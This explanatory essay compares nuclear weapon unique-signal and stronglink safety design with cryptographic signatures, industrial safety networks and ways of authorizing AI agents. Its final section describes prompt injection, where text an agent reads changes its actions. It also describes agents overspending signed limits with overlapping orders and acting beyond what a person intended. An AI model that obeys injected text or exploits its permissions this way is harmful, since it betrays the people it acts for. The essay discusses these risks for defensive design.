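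A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft experiences many of the same conditions as one dropped deliberately, as the Goldsboro accident showed. Cooper writes that without human input, a trajectory signal is hard to distinguish from the effects of an accident. Ideally, each event in the signal would depend on separate evidence that the weapon was in flight. Designers tried the pull of a lanyard, the activation of a battery, the deployment of wings, the firing of a motor and the S-turns of a missile. Most of these are not independent, and they often happen in a set order, so one early fault might set off several of them.

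Some designers made the checks stricter, so that each produced the correct event only if the missile was within narrow limits, for example at a particular altitude or speed. But a missile that behaved in a completely unexpected way might fail every check and produce the exact inverse of the pattern, which a single inverting circuit would turn into the correct signal.

Cooper also describes a design from outside Sandia for the MC2935, a trajectory stronglink. The missile's processor received a 32-bit starting number, and each of 16 checks added another number to it. The last 24 bits of the total became the signal's 24 events. Each added number was the previous one with its bits rotated by one or two places, so repeating the first two checks eight times would also have produced the correct pattern. Those two checks took place before the missile's flight, so once the starting number had arrived,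 a program stuck in a short loop could have produced the signal on the ground.

Flight sensing is still useful. After a crew has entered the intent signal, a trajectory stronglink should continue to block arming until the weapon has left the aircraft and flown as expected.

### From one human signal to two

In the late 1970s Sandia added human intent to the trajectory subsystem of the B77 and B83 bombs, a method called intent enablement. The weapon combined the human signal with the flight signal, event by event, and used the result to drive the trajectory stronglink. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this kind of mixing with patterns from a later design. The first eight events are:

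| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human signal** | B | A | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| **Flight signal** | A | A | B | B | B | A | A | B |
| **Result** | A | B | A | A | A | A | B | A |

The result is A where the two signals differ and B where they match. If the flight signal alone reached the stronglink, it would lock the mechanism at the second event.

The Defense Department supplied only one human signal at the time, so the same signal had to open the intent stronglink and help open the trajectory stronglink. Cooper calls this an interim solution because it made the two subsystems less independent. An accident that released the human signal and imitated the flight would open both stronglinks, just as it would have without the mixing. The mixing helped in accidents that broke the intent stronglink by force, because the trajectory stronglink would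 still need a human signal that nobody had sent.

Sandia's preferred solution was double intent, which uses two unrelated human signals, one for each subsystem, so an accident would have to release both. In the fullest version, the weapon also mixes the second human signal with a flight signal, as in the table. This keeps the second stronglink locked during the dangerous period between a crew entering both human signals and releasing the weapon.

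Cooper reports that the Pershing II missile was the first to use a form of double intent. The warheads for the later SRAM II and SRAM T missiles would also have accepted two independent human signals, but neither missile was fielded. For the SRAM II, the Air Force had agreed to provide two signals that were separate but not independent. The Department of Defense's general description of modern weapons still pairs one human signal with one trajectory signal, though it is brief and might leave out any mixing. Double intent therefore seems to have remained mostly a goal.

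### Keeping the pattern on a separate key

Spray and Cooper want the source to contain no trace of the pattern until an operator needs it. They propose putting the pattern on a separate component that the operator inserts into a reader. The component could be a key with a read-only memory (a chip whose contents do not change in use), a tape cassette, a smart card or a printed bar code. The reader takes one event at a time from the component and passes it into the channel.

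The component must carry the complete pattern, event by event. If it held only a short code for the reader to expand, the reader would contain part of the pattern. A reader that contains none of the pattern cannot produce the signal when empty, so engineers can design it for normal conditions only and treat it as the start of the channel.

Keeping the key separate protects the source of the signal by isolating it, while incompatibility protects the channel. Cooper suggests storing the key in an "inclusion region" apart from the communication system. The protection the key provides depends heavily on how well it is stored, because a key left in the reader is no safer than a pattern stored in a computer.

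The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) includes a similar rule. The information needed to generate the unique signal must be "physically unavailable" to the generator until required, and the system must erase it after sending the signal. The manual calls sending the signal "prearming." Its failure limits indicate how much protection a weapon loses after prearming. In normal conditions, the chance that a crew's equipment sends the signal by accident must be below one in a million over the lifetime of the aircraft or other delivery vehicle. Once the crew has prearmed a weapon but not yet released it, the limit for a failure of the arming and fuzing system is one in 10,000 per weapon.

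### Bumps, mistakes and the "friendly fiddler"

People can also send a signal without meaning to. Spray and Cooper want mechanical features to stop an inattentive operator from inserting the signal by bumping or pressing something. They also want an obvious, continuous indication of whether anyone has inserted it, such as a seal wire that breaks. The seal is for the "friendly fiddler," apparently a well-meaning person who cannot leave the controls alone.

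A key also prevents typing errors, any one of which could lock a single-try stronglink during an authorized use.

Spray and Cooper prefer to guard against accidental insertion of the key with a physical gap between the key and the reader, because a gap needs no working electronics. They reject a circuit or program that detects the insertion and blocks the signal, because in a fire it might fail to do either.

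Training or testing with the real pattern could also leave a copy of it in the equipment, which is why Spray and Cooper recommend the deliberately bad patterns described earlier. Cooper describes two ways this could happen. The equipment might fail to erase a permanent memory, and the person responsible for checking might miss the error. Alternatively, a memory that had often held the pattern might return to it at start-up or after an upset. Two independent tests, one electrical and one by X-ray or similar imaging, confirm that each stronglink is in its reset position on delivery.

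### Checking the generator

A source device must also send the right signal when the crew wants it to. In the mid-1970s, the Air Force asked Sandia for a tester that would accept a proper unique signal and reject an improper one. *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, a 1980 report by Warren Merritt and David Kestly, describes the resulting tester, a sealed 10.5-pound box. It connected to the weapon cable at the pylon, where the aircraft carries the weapon, so it checked the aircraft's wiring as well as the generator.

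The comparator was designed around the signal for the MC2969, Sandia's first stronglink. It checked that the voltage rose above 21.5 volts for each pulse and fell below 1.2 volts afterwards, because the stronglink's solenoids had to release as well as operate. It also measured the length of each pulse and the gap after it, and ignored pulses and dropouts shorter than two milliseconds, much as real solenoids do. If the whole sequence was correct, it sent back the response a weapon would give.

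During development, engineers found that the stronglink's mechanism could not handle the original pulse lengths, and they changed the signal's timing in February 1976. A contractor then built 56 comparators for the Air Force at about $4,500 each.

A successful test showed that the correct signal reached the weapon's connector when someone requested it. This is good evidence of reliability, but not evidence about whether a burning generator might send the signal by itself. The test also required the real pattern, which Spray and Cooper later advised against using in routine tests. The risk is lower where the pulses travel over plain cable, because the cable keeps no copy of the pattern.

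The comparator's electronic design resembled that of the T1549, another Sandia tester, which checked the codes for permissive action links. The two testers served different purposes, because the unique signal existed only for safety.

### Safety and use control

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a device that prevents the arming or launch of a weapon until someone enters a prescribed code. The code must be secret because the device is meant to stop people from using the weapon without permission. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists versions from a four-digit electromechanical switch to a switch with multiple 12-digit codes. Most of the later ones lock after a limited number of tries.

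A PAL gives far more protection against a thief than a unique signal does, even though a six-digit code has only a million possible values and a 24-event signal has 16.8 million possible patterns. The thief does not know the PAL code and gets few guesses. Publishing the code would make the PAL nearly useless, but publishing a unique signal makes a lightning strike no more likely to produce it.

Other codes control whole weapon systems. The Department of Defense states that crews of land-based and submarine-launched strategic missiles need a code from outside before they can launch, and that strategic bomber crews need one to use their nuclear weapons. Crews receive the codes with the order, once the President has authorized it.

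The Department of the Air Force requires designers to keep prearming separate from authorization, its term for the function that PALs and similar devices control. It sets numerical limits for accidental prearming but lists the limit for authorization as "not applicable." For aircraft, evaluators must assume that the authorization device has already been activated, and the system must still meet the safety criteria. Evaluators therefore give a PAL no credit for preventing accidents. They can give it some credit in a ground-launched missile, but only if the military agrees not to activate it until immediately before use.

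Safety, security and control are not completely separate. In a manual amended in 2021, the Department of Defense describes them as interrelated and requires officials to consider how a decision about one affects the others. Flight sensors serve two of these purposes, because they can prevent a weapon from working after either an accident on the ground or a theft.

### What the Air Force requires of software

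The same computers may handle both the unique signal and authorization codes. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires programs to overwrite both after sending them, because a thief could read and use an authorization code left in memory, and a fault could send a unique signal left there.

Under the Air Force software manual, programs must not contain the unique signal "in a directly usable form" and may assemble it only after an operator acts. This is looser than Spray and Cooper's rule, which forbids any knowledge of the pattern in the channel. Taken alone, the manual's wording might allow a program to build the pattern from a few keystrokes and some stored constants, like the five-keystroke design that Cooper criticized. The requirement that the information be physically unavailable is a stronger reason to reject such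 a program. The manual also allows standard error-correcting codes without restricting them to one event at a time, a limit that Spray and Cooper impose.

Before a program issues the final irreversible command, it must have received two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. Prearming followed by release would count, as would prearming and authorization. A PAL code that the crew entered before the nuclear mission began does not count as one of the two, which makes sense because a code entered hours earlier is poor evidence of what the crew wants now.

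The software manual also requires that a malicious actor be unable to forge critical messages, and that the receiver authenticate the sender when such a message comes by radio or over equipment outside the weapon system's immediate control. Neither requirement follows from the unique signal's protection against accidents. The Air Force was rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new version later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

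### An insider, a thief and a false order

If a crew member who properly holds the key decides to arm a weapon without an order, the key supplies the right pattern and the intent stronglink opens. The signal is supposed to show that a person means to arm the weapon, and this person does. Any protection has to come from other people or from something the insider lacks, such as the PAL code.

The Department of Defense's two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act. The Air Force also requires that no two independent errors or unauthorized acts can lead to the authorization, prearming, arming, launch or release of a weapon. That requirement does not cover three such acts, which one determined insider might commit. The PAL also stops being an obstacle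 once the crew has entered a genuine code.

A thief who has stolen a weapon and knows its pattern can send that pattern. The PAL's secret code and limited number of tries are meant to stop such a thief. Some weapons also have a system that automatically destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them. The trajectory stronglink may be a further obstacle, but the odds calculated for accidents don't measure how long it would delay someone deliberately trying to defeat it.

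In the third case, an operator receives a false order and believes it. The operator deliberately inserts the key and gives every affirmation the software requires. The human intent is real, but nobody with authority has ordered the action. A code that only the real chain of command can supply would expose a forged order. If the forger has stolen the code or tricked an official into sending it, however, the order will pass the check, and the PAL and the intent stronglink will both accept correct inputs from an operator who has followed the procedure.

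## What a valid cryptographic signature shows

A sender can attach a cryptographic check value, such as a signature, to an order so that the receiver can recognize a forgery. Computing the value takes a secret key that a forger should not have. The unique signal guards against accidents, not people. But both methods block an action until one particular pattern of information arrives, so a signature might also protect against accidents.

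### Authentication codes

The simpler method is a message authentication code, in which the sender and the receiver share one secret key. NIST's *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a scheme that uses the key both to produce and to verify a tag, a short string of bits that accompanies the message. Suppose a control room orders the controller at a chemical plant to open valve 7:

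1. The control room feeds the order and the key into a public formula, which gives the tag.
2. It sends the order and the tag together.
3. The controller feeds the order it received and its own copy of the key into the same formula.
4. It compares the result with the tag that arrived, and opens the valve only if they match.

NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) specifies a widely used formula:

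tag = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ message))

Here K is the key, and H is a hash function, which condenses data of any length into a fixed number of bits, often 256. The constants ipad and opad are fixed. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and ‖ joins strings end to end. Changing "valve 7" to "valve 8" would change about half the bits of the tag, so the old tag would no longer match the message.

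A match shows that somebody with the key computed the tag for exactly this order, but not which of the two key holders did so. The controller could have produced the tag itself, since in step 3 of every check it computes the correct tag for whatever order has arrived. The correct tag is then briefly in the controller's memory, next to the tag being tested. Sandia's ban on pre-storage is meant to keep this kind of information out of the channel. A fault that made the controller compare the computed tag with itself would let any order through.

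### Digital signatures and code signing

A digital signature avoids sharing the secret. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. RSA, one of the oldest methods, is a good illustration. The signer reduces the message to a hash, h, and computes the signature

s = hᵈ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The verifier computes sᵉ mod N and checks that the result equals the hash of the message that arrived. The numbers N and e are public, and d is private.

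With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 5 gives a signature of 14, because 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. The verifier cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, matching the hash. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out d, so real signers use an N of more than 600 digits, which should be too hard to factor. They also pad the hash in a prescribed way.

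According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *FIPS 186-5*, the current US standard, adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence to convince a third party. An authentication code cannot be used this way, because the recipient could have made it.

The mathematics doesn't fully support NIST's wording about the signatory. The verifier has only a message, a signature and a public key. If a thief copies the private key, or malicious software gets the signer's computer to use it, the resulting signature is as valid as one the owner intended. So if the algorithm is sound and the verifier works, a successful check shows that the private key was used to sign exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who caused the signing, whether that person understood the message,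 or whether the message is safe to obey.

A valid signature does not show that the order is still current. The signature on an order to open valve 7 remains valid after the valve has closed, and a network that stores messages could deliver the order again a week later. Designers prevent this by including a counter, a one-time random number or an expiry time in the signed data. The verifier then has to store the numbers it has accepted or have a reliable clock.

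Code signing applies the same method to programs. A software company builds a program, hashes the file, signs the hash and attaches a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to that company. Often a timestamping service also signs the date. The user's computer hashes the file again and checks the signature. It then traces the certificate back to an authority on its trusted list and looks for a notice that the authority has revoked the certificate. If these checks pass, the file has not changed since someone signed it with a key that the authority linked to the company's name, but nobody has to have examined what the program does.

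### Random noise against 128 bits

A 128-bit tag has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so random bits match the correct one about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries. A fault that made a billion random tries a second for 30 days would make about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ tries and have about a 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ chance of a match. A single random try at a 24-event signal has about a 1 in 17 million chance. Random numbers are even less likely to pass as a signature than to match a tag, succeeding about once in 10⁷⁷ tries with a common method based on 256-bit elliptic curves.

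Cryptography also copes better with bias. Sandia's engineers have to balance a pattern against bias, but a tag needs no such care. Suppose a damaged circuit produces each tag t with some probability q(t), however lopsided. If the correct tag is equally likely to be any of the 2¹²⁸ values, the chance of a match is

Σ q(t) × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁸

because the probabilities q(t) add up to 1. A circuit that produces only zeros has the same chance as one that produces pure noise. The randomness comes from the key, so nobody has to assume anything about the biases of the accident. Strictly, this is an average over all the keys that the designers might have chosen, and for one particular key and order the correct tag could happen to be all zeros. But the tag changes with every message, so an unlucky value would affect only one message, while a stronglink's pattern usually stays the same for the life of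 the weapon.

The calculation assumes that the fault has no access to the key or to a valid tag. For protection against people, the key must also be truly random. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how the Debian project made keys guessable by changing its version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Only about 32,000 possible keys remained for each common type and size, so an attacker could try them all. Random noise, however, was no more likely than before to form a valid tag.

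Some systems lose much of the advantage by shortening the tag. AUTOSAR, a software standard for cars, includes a profile with a 24-bit tag because messages on a car's internal network are small. Random bits are as likely to match this tag as they are to match a 24-event signal. If a fault made a thousand tries a second and the receiver allowed unlimited tries, a match would take less than five hours on average.

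### Properties other than the odds

The comparison comes out differently for other properties that make a stronglink safe.

| | Unique signal and stronglink | Authentication code | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where is the secret?** | No secret needed; the pattern is in steel teeth and on the operator's separate component | Same key in the sender's and the verifier's memory | Private key with the signer; only the public key in the verifier |
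| **Can one action release the whole authorization?** | At the source, yes, if an operator inserts the component; in the channel, no, because each event travels separately | Yes, one computation or one stored message | Yes, one computation or one stored message |
| **What happens after a wrong input?** | Most stronglinks lock until someone resets them by hand | The verifier usually rejects the message and waits for another | The verifier usually rejects the message and waits for another |
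| **What survives a fire?** | A steel mechanism that should keep blocking energy until the weaklink fails | Nothing predictable, unless designers add separate protection | Nothing predictable, unless designers add separate protection |

Splitting a signature into 24 messages would not make it resemble a unique signal, because all of its bits come from a single computation. One mistaken request to the signing device produces them all. Requiring signatures from several keys, held by different people on different equipment, would come closer.

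With 128-bit tags, a wrong input is so unlikely to pass by chance that the verifier does not need to lock after rejecting one. Locking would also let an attacker disable the system with a single bad message. But without a lock, the verifier checks every further message, and damaged hardware could wrongly accept one of them.

Fire is a more basic problem. Manufacturers typically rate commercial chips for temperatures up to about 85°C and many automotive chips up to 125°C. Above the rated temperature, they don't guarantee how a chip will behave, and it might fail safely or dangerously.

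The verifier must also pass on its decision, which in a simple design it does by putting a voltage on a wire that operates a relay or a motor. A stray voltage on that wire then has the same effect as a valid signature, however many bits the signature has. By contrast, a stray pulse on the last stretch of wire to a stronglink counts as only one event out of 24. The discriminator that checks the events is part of the mechanism that blocks the energy path, so no wire between them carries a single approval signal.

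### One decision that a fault can skip

A verifier may perform thousands of calculations on a signature, but it usually ends with a single decision to proceed or stop. If a disturbance has a one-in-a-million chance of making the processor skip that decision, a bad order has about the same chance of getting through, whether the tag has 128 bits or 256. Cooper warned about the same kind of weakness in weapon systems that depend on one-bit answers.

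In 2019 Espressif, the maker of the widely used ESP32 chip, warned customers that an attacker could physically disturb the processor during start-up and make it bypass the check on its software. The chip then ran a program it should have rejected. The attacker did not need the key or a valid check value. The attack shows that such a bypass is physically possible, but it is poor evidence of how often an accident would cause one, because the disturbance was deliberate and carefully timed.

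Programming errors can do the same without any disturbance. In February 2014 Apple fixed a bug in its iPhone and Mac software. One duplicated line of code had made the program skip a signature check and report success. The bug had been on iPhones since 2012. Until the fix, an impostor could pose as a secure website without forging a signature.

A bug in Java, a programming language widely used in business, is closer to the accidents that worried Sandia's engineers. In April 2022 Oracle, which maintains Java, fixed several versions that accepted a blank signature, with both of its numbers zero, for any message. Random noise still had almost no chance of passing, but a dead circuit or an empty memory could easily supply zeros, and this very ordinary kind of fault would have passed every time. Sandia's engineers designed the unique signal to avoid this situation, in which regular behavior is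 more dangerous than randomness.

Chip designers now build in some resistance to such faults. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, represents "true" and "false" in its most sensitive programs with 11-bit patterns that differ in eight places, so one flipped bit cannot turn "false" into "true". The programs also repeat important comparisons. As with the unique signal, several things have to go wrong to defeat these protections. But the repeated checks run on the same chip, so a single disturbance might affect them all.

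### The black channel in factories

Industrial safety networks are probably the nearest civil counterpart to the unique signal. The signal from an emergency-stop button may have to reach a machine through the same cables and switches as ordinary data. One option is to certify all this equipment for safety, which engineers call a white channel. IEC 61784-3, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, also allows a "black channel," in which only the devices at the two ends need safety certification.

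The sending device adds a sequence number, a connection identifier and a check code to each safety message. The receiver recalculates the code, checks the number and the identifier, and runs a timer. These measures are meant to catch every way a network can mishandle a message, such as corrupting, losing, repeating, delaying or misdirecting it. If a check fails or no valid message arrives in time, the machine goes to a safe state, usually by stopping.

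The reasoning is very similar to that of Spray and Cooper, who also exempt from safety analysis a channel that follows their rules and allow the signal only a small part of the permitted risk. Under IEC 61784-3, communication normally gets at most 1 percent of the failure limit for the whole safety function. At the third of the four industrial safety levels, the whole function must average less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, so the limit for communication is one in a billion hours.

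Check codes can also make randomness the worst case. With some codes, a moderate rate of bit errors is more likely to go undetected than complete noise. Coding theorists call a code "proper" if the chance of an undetected error only rises as the bit error rate goes from zero to one half, which is complete noise. For a proper code with r check bits, that chance is at most about 2⁻ʳ, provided that the errors are independent and equally likely to change a 0 or a 1.

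PROFIsafe, one of the protocols in the IEC series, has used codes of 24 and 32 bits. A 24-bit code lets through about one completely scrambled message in 17 million. Used on its own, it would keep the rate of accepted scrambled messages within one in a billion per hour only if such messages arrived no more than about once every 60 hours. A receiver that relied on it would therefore have to treat bad messages as a sign of danger and stop the machine, rather than keep discarding them and carrying on, much as a stronglink locks after a wrong event.

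But the black channel handles complete messages, which Sandia's rules forbid. A network switch can store a valid message and resend it later. The receiver depends on the sequence number and the timer to reject it, but Sandia's rules also forbid position numbers.

The check code is also a public calculation that ordinary network equipment might perform. If the network uses the same code, both checks could miss the same error, so safety engineers have to consider how the two codes interact. They also need separate security measures against attackers, who can calculate a check code as easily as the sender can.

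The devices at both ends of a black channel are electronic, and they are certified for stated temperatures, vibration and electrical interference, but not for a factory fire. This is usually acceptable because a machine that loses power or contact can stop. The black channel is therefore good evidence that check codes allow a safety analysis to exclude an untrusted network, but weak evidence that an electronic verifier could replace a stronglink in a crash.

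### Malicious software with valid signatures

An attacker who can get a genuine signature doesn't need to interfere with the verifier. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it had revoked more than 200 code-signing certificates used by a criminal group it calls Vanilla Tempest. The group had set up websites that imitated the download page for Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. People who ran the installer from these sites got a back door called Oyster, which the group used to prepare for attacks with Rhysida ransomware. The group obtained its signatures through Microsoft's own signing service and three commercial providers, SSL.com, DigiCert and GlobalSign.

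The signatures correctly showed that nobody had altered the installers since someone with access to a signing account signed them, but not that the developers of Teams had made them or that they were safe to run. The number of certificates suggests that the group could replace them fairly easily. Revoking a certificate helps only after somebody has noticed the abuse, and only on computers that receive the revocation notice.

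The signer in that case was an impostor, but in the SolarWinds attack of 2020 it was the right company. Intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the system that SolarWinds used to build its network-management software. They added a back door, and SolarWinds then signed the resulting updates with its own key. As many as 18,000 customers installed them. The signature correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds and had not changed since signing. A stricter signature check would have made no difference, because the back door was already in the software when SolarWinds signed it.

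### Weaknesses that AI systems found

Signatures also depend on mathematical assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on the work, explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and that it recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. A correctly working verifier would accept these signatures. The attack did not affect any production system.

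The next announcement was a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, in which Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any signature scheme is affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

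The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the statement, "have always existed." People had relied on the affected algorithms without knowing about the weaknesses. If an attacker learned to forge signatures made with one of these algorithms, old signatures would also lose much of their value as evidence, because the attacker could backdate forgeries. A separate timestamp made with an unaffected method would help distinguish old signatures from backdated ones.

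These discoveries weaken the claim that only the key holder could have signed, because mathematical shortcuts help a forger. They do not change the odds that random noise, such as a surge from lightning, would produce a valid signature. The safety claim for the unique signal does not cover forgers, so no advance in mathematics could refute it.

A verifier may also have to change its algorithm during its lifetime. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch. The agency also wanted them to build "crypto-agility," the ability to replace one algorithm with another. Replacing an algorithm is difficult in devices whose algorithm or public key is fixed in hardware. Making the verifier easier to update solves that problem,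 but the update mechanism then needs protection too, because anyone who can replace the verifier's program can remove the check.

### Proving that the verifier's program is correct

AI has also made it easier to rule out errors like Apple's duplicated line through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A small, trusted program called a kernel checks every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Until recently, formal verification took experts years and was too expensive for most software.

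Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic turned the expected results into statements about every possible input up to a size limit. Claude then wrote the proofs and fixed some bugs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks and covers inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor.

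These proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks at 239 entry points. This is useful but not enough for a signature verifier, because a program that accepted every signature could also be free of these faults.

Other projects in 2026 came closer to what a verifier needs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the machine code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One property was authentication, which means that a message comes from the claimed party. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the required properties and the processor's behavior.

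In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They proved that 16,700 lines of code meet their specifications, using about 14 lines of proof material per line of code. Their additions to the library include an experimental version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes. Verification can now be quite cheap. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports a full verification that took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in AI model fees, though it covered only the portable version of the code and not the faster versions for particular processors.

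A proof establishes only the property that was specified. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how people state the theorem, and that human experts often have to check the wording. If the specification did not exclude blank signatures, a program could satisfy it and still accept them. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by Cryspen, a firm that sells verified cryptographic software, argues that the method's great strength is eliminating whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program. Reviewers can then concentrate on the rest.

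The proofs also assume that the processor executes every instruction as specified. Trying to prove that a program accepts only valid signatures would have exposed Apple's duplicated line and Java's blank signatures. It would not have protected the ESP32, because the attack made the processor depart from its specification.

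## How actions started by AI systems are authorized

Even a verifier that works perfectly accepts whatever the key holder signs. When an AI agent starts an action, protection therefore depends on who holds the key and how much the holder knows about the action when signing it. The agent can hold a credential itself, act within limits that a person signed earlier, or ask a person to approve each action, preferably on a separate device.

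*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) calls the common goal authenticated delegation. A service receiving a request should be able to verify that it comes from an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions the action needs. An agent could pass all three checks and still do something that person would have refused, because permissions usually cover far more actions than the person has in mind.

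Official guidance is still at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking industry how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February draft received more than 600 formal responses, but in November NIST was still planning the project that would demonstrate a solution.

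### The agent holds a credential

Many agents get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without learning the password. Booth and colleagues describe it as the main way to authorize agents in the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. Suppose someone wants an agent to manage their calendar:

1. The agent's software sends the person to the calendar company's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as reading and changing events.
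2. The person logs in and agrees.
3. The company issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions and usually expires after a set time.
4. The agent's software attaches the token to each request.
5. The calendar service checks the token and carries out any request that the permissions cover.

The person makes one decision, in step 2, before anyone knows which events the agent will change. In the simplest version, anyone who copies the token can use it. Extensions to OAuth can tie a token to a private key, so that a thief needs both. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These measures do little to stop an agent that properly holds the token from using it badly.

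### Limits signed in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets a person set narrower limits. Google announced it in September 2025 for purchases made by AI agents. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away, and further standardization has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 calls its signed permissions mandates. An "open" mandate sets limits, and a "closed" one authorizes a particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes roughly this sequence:

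1. The user asks the agent to buy something, such as a pair of shoes.
2. The agent drafts open mandates that list acceptable products, merchants and payment limits.
3. A "trusted surface" shows these limits to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs the mandates with the user's key or a key belonging to the agent's provider.
4. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
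5. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly that checkout, using its own key.
6. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credential check the signatures and compare the purchase with the limits. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead.

One example in the documentation allows the purchase of one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant and expires after an hour. The open mandate identifies the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate would also need the agent's private key to use it. If a verifier does not recognize a limit, it must treat the purchase as outside the limits.

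AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the trusted surface to be ordinary software with no language model in it. This guards against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, changes what the agent does. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the signed limits to contain the damage. Spray and Cooper similarly assumed that stray electricity would reach the stronglink.

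### A person approves each action

AP2 also has a mode in which the user stays present and approves the finished checkout. Banks in the European Union already do something similar for online payments. Their rules require the code that authorizes a payment to be specific to its amount and payee, and the bank has to make the payer aware of both. Applied to an AI agent, approval on a separate device would work like this:

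1. The agent proposes an action but has no credential that could carry it out.
2. The verifier sends the details to the approver's device.
3. The device displays them in terms the approver can understand.
4. The approver agrees, and the device signs those exact details with a key that the agent cannot reach.
5. The verifier checks the signature and carries out that action once.

The device serves the same purpose as the separate key that weapon crews insert. A related AP2 rule requires providers that sign on a user's behalf to ensure that the agent cannot reach the signing key or use it without the trusted surface.

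### How the arrangements compare with a unique signal

Sandia's engineers wanted to keep the pattern out of the system until a person needed it, and to prevent any single fault from releasing all of it. A person approving an agent's action also has to know what the action is.

| | Agent holds a credential | Limits signed in advance | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the means of authorization already in the system?** | Yes, until the token expires or someone revokes it | Yes, until the mandate expires or the agent has used it | No, the key stays in the approver's device |
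| **Can one error release all of it?** | Yes, for anything the token permits | Yes, for any purchase within the limits | Yes, but one mistaken approval covers only one action |
| **Does the approver see what will be executed?** | No, only a list of permissions | No, only the limits | Yes, if the device shows the real action |

An agent that works while its owner is asleep must carry its means of authorization, so the first two arrangements cannot follow Sandia's ban on pre-storage. Designers can only reduce the damage an error could cause. For example, a token that lets an agent read a calendar for an hour is much safer than one that lets it delete a company's databases for a year.

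Limits also have to hold when an agent uses the same permission twice. Suppose a person allows an agent to spend $100, and the agent sends two $80 orders almost simultaneously. Each order is within the limit, so two verifiers that do not communicate could accept both. AP2 tells agents not to sign overlapping purchases, but only says that payment companies "may" reject them. Enforcement therefore depends partly on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code check each purchase before it is signed with the agent's key, which would remove much of this weakness.

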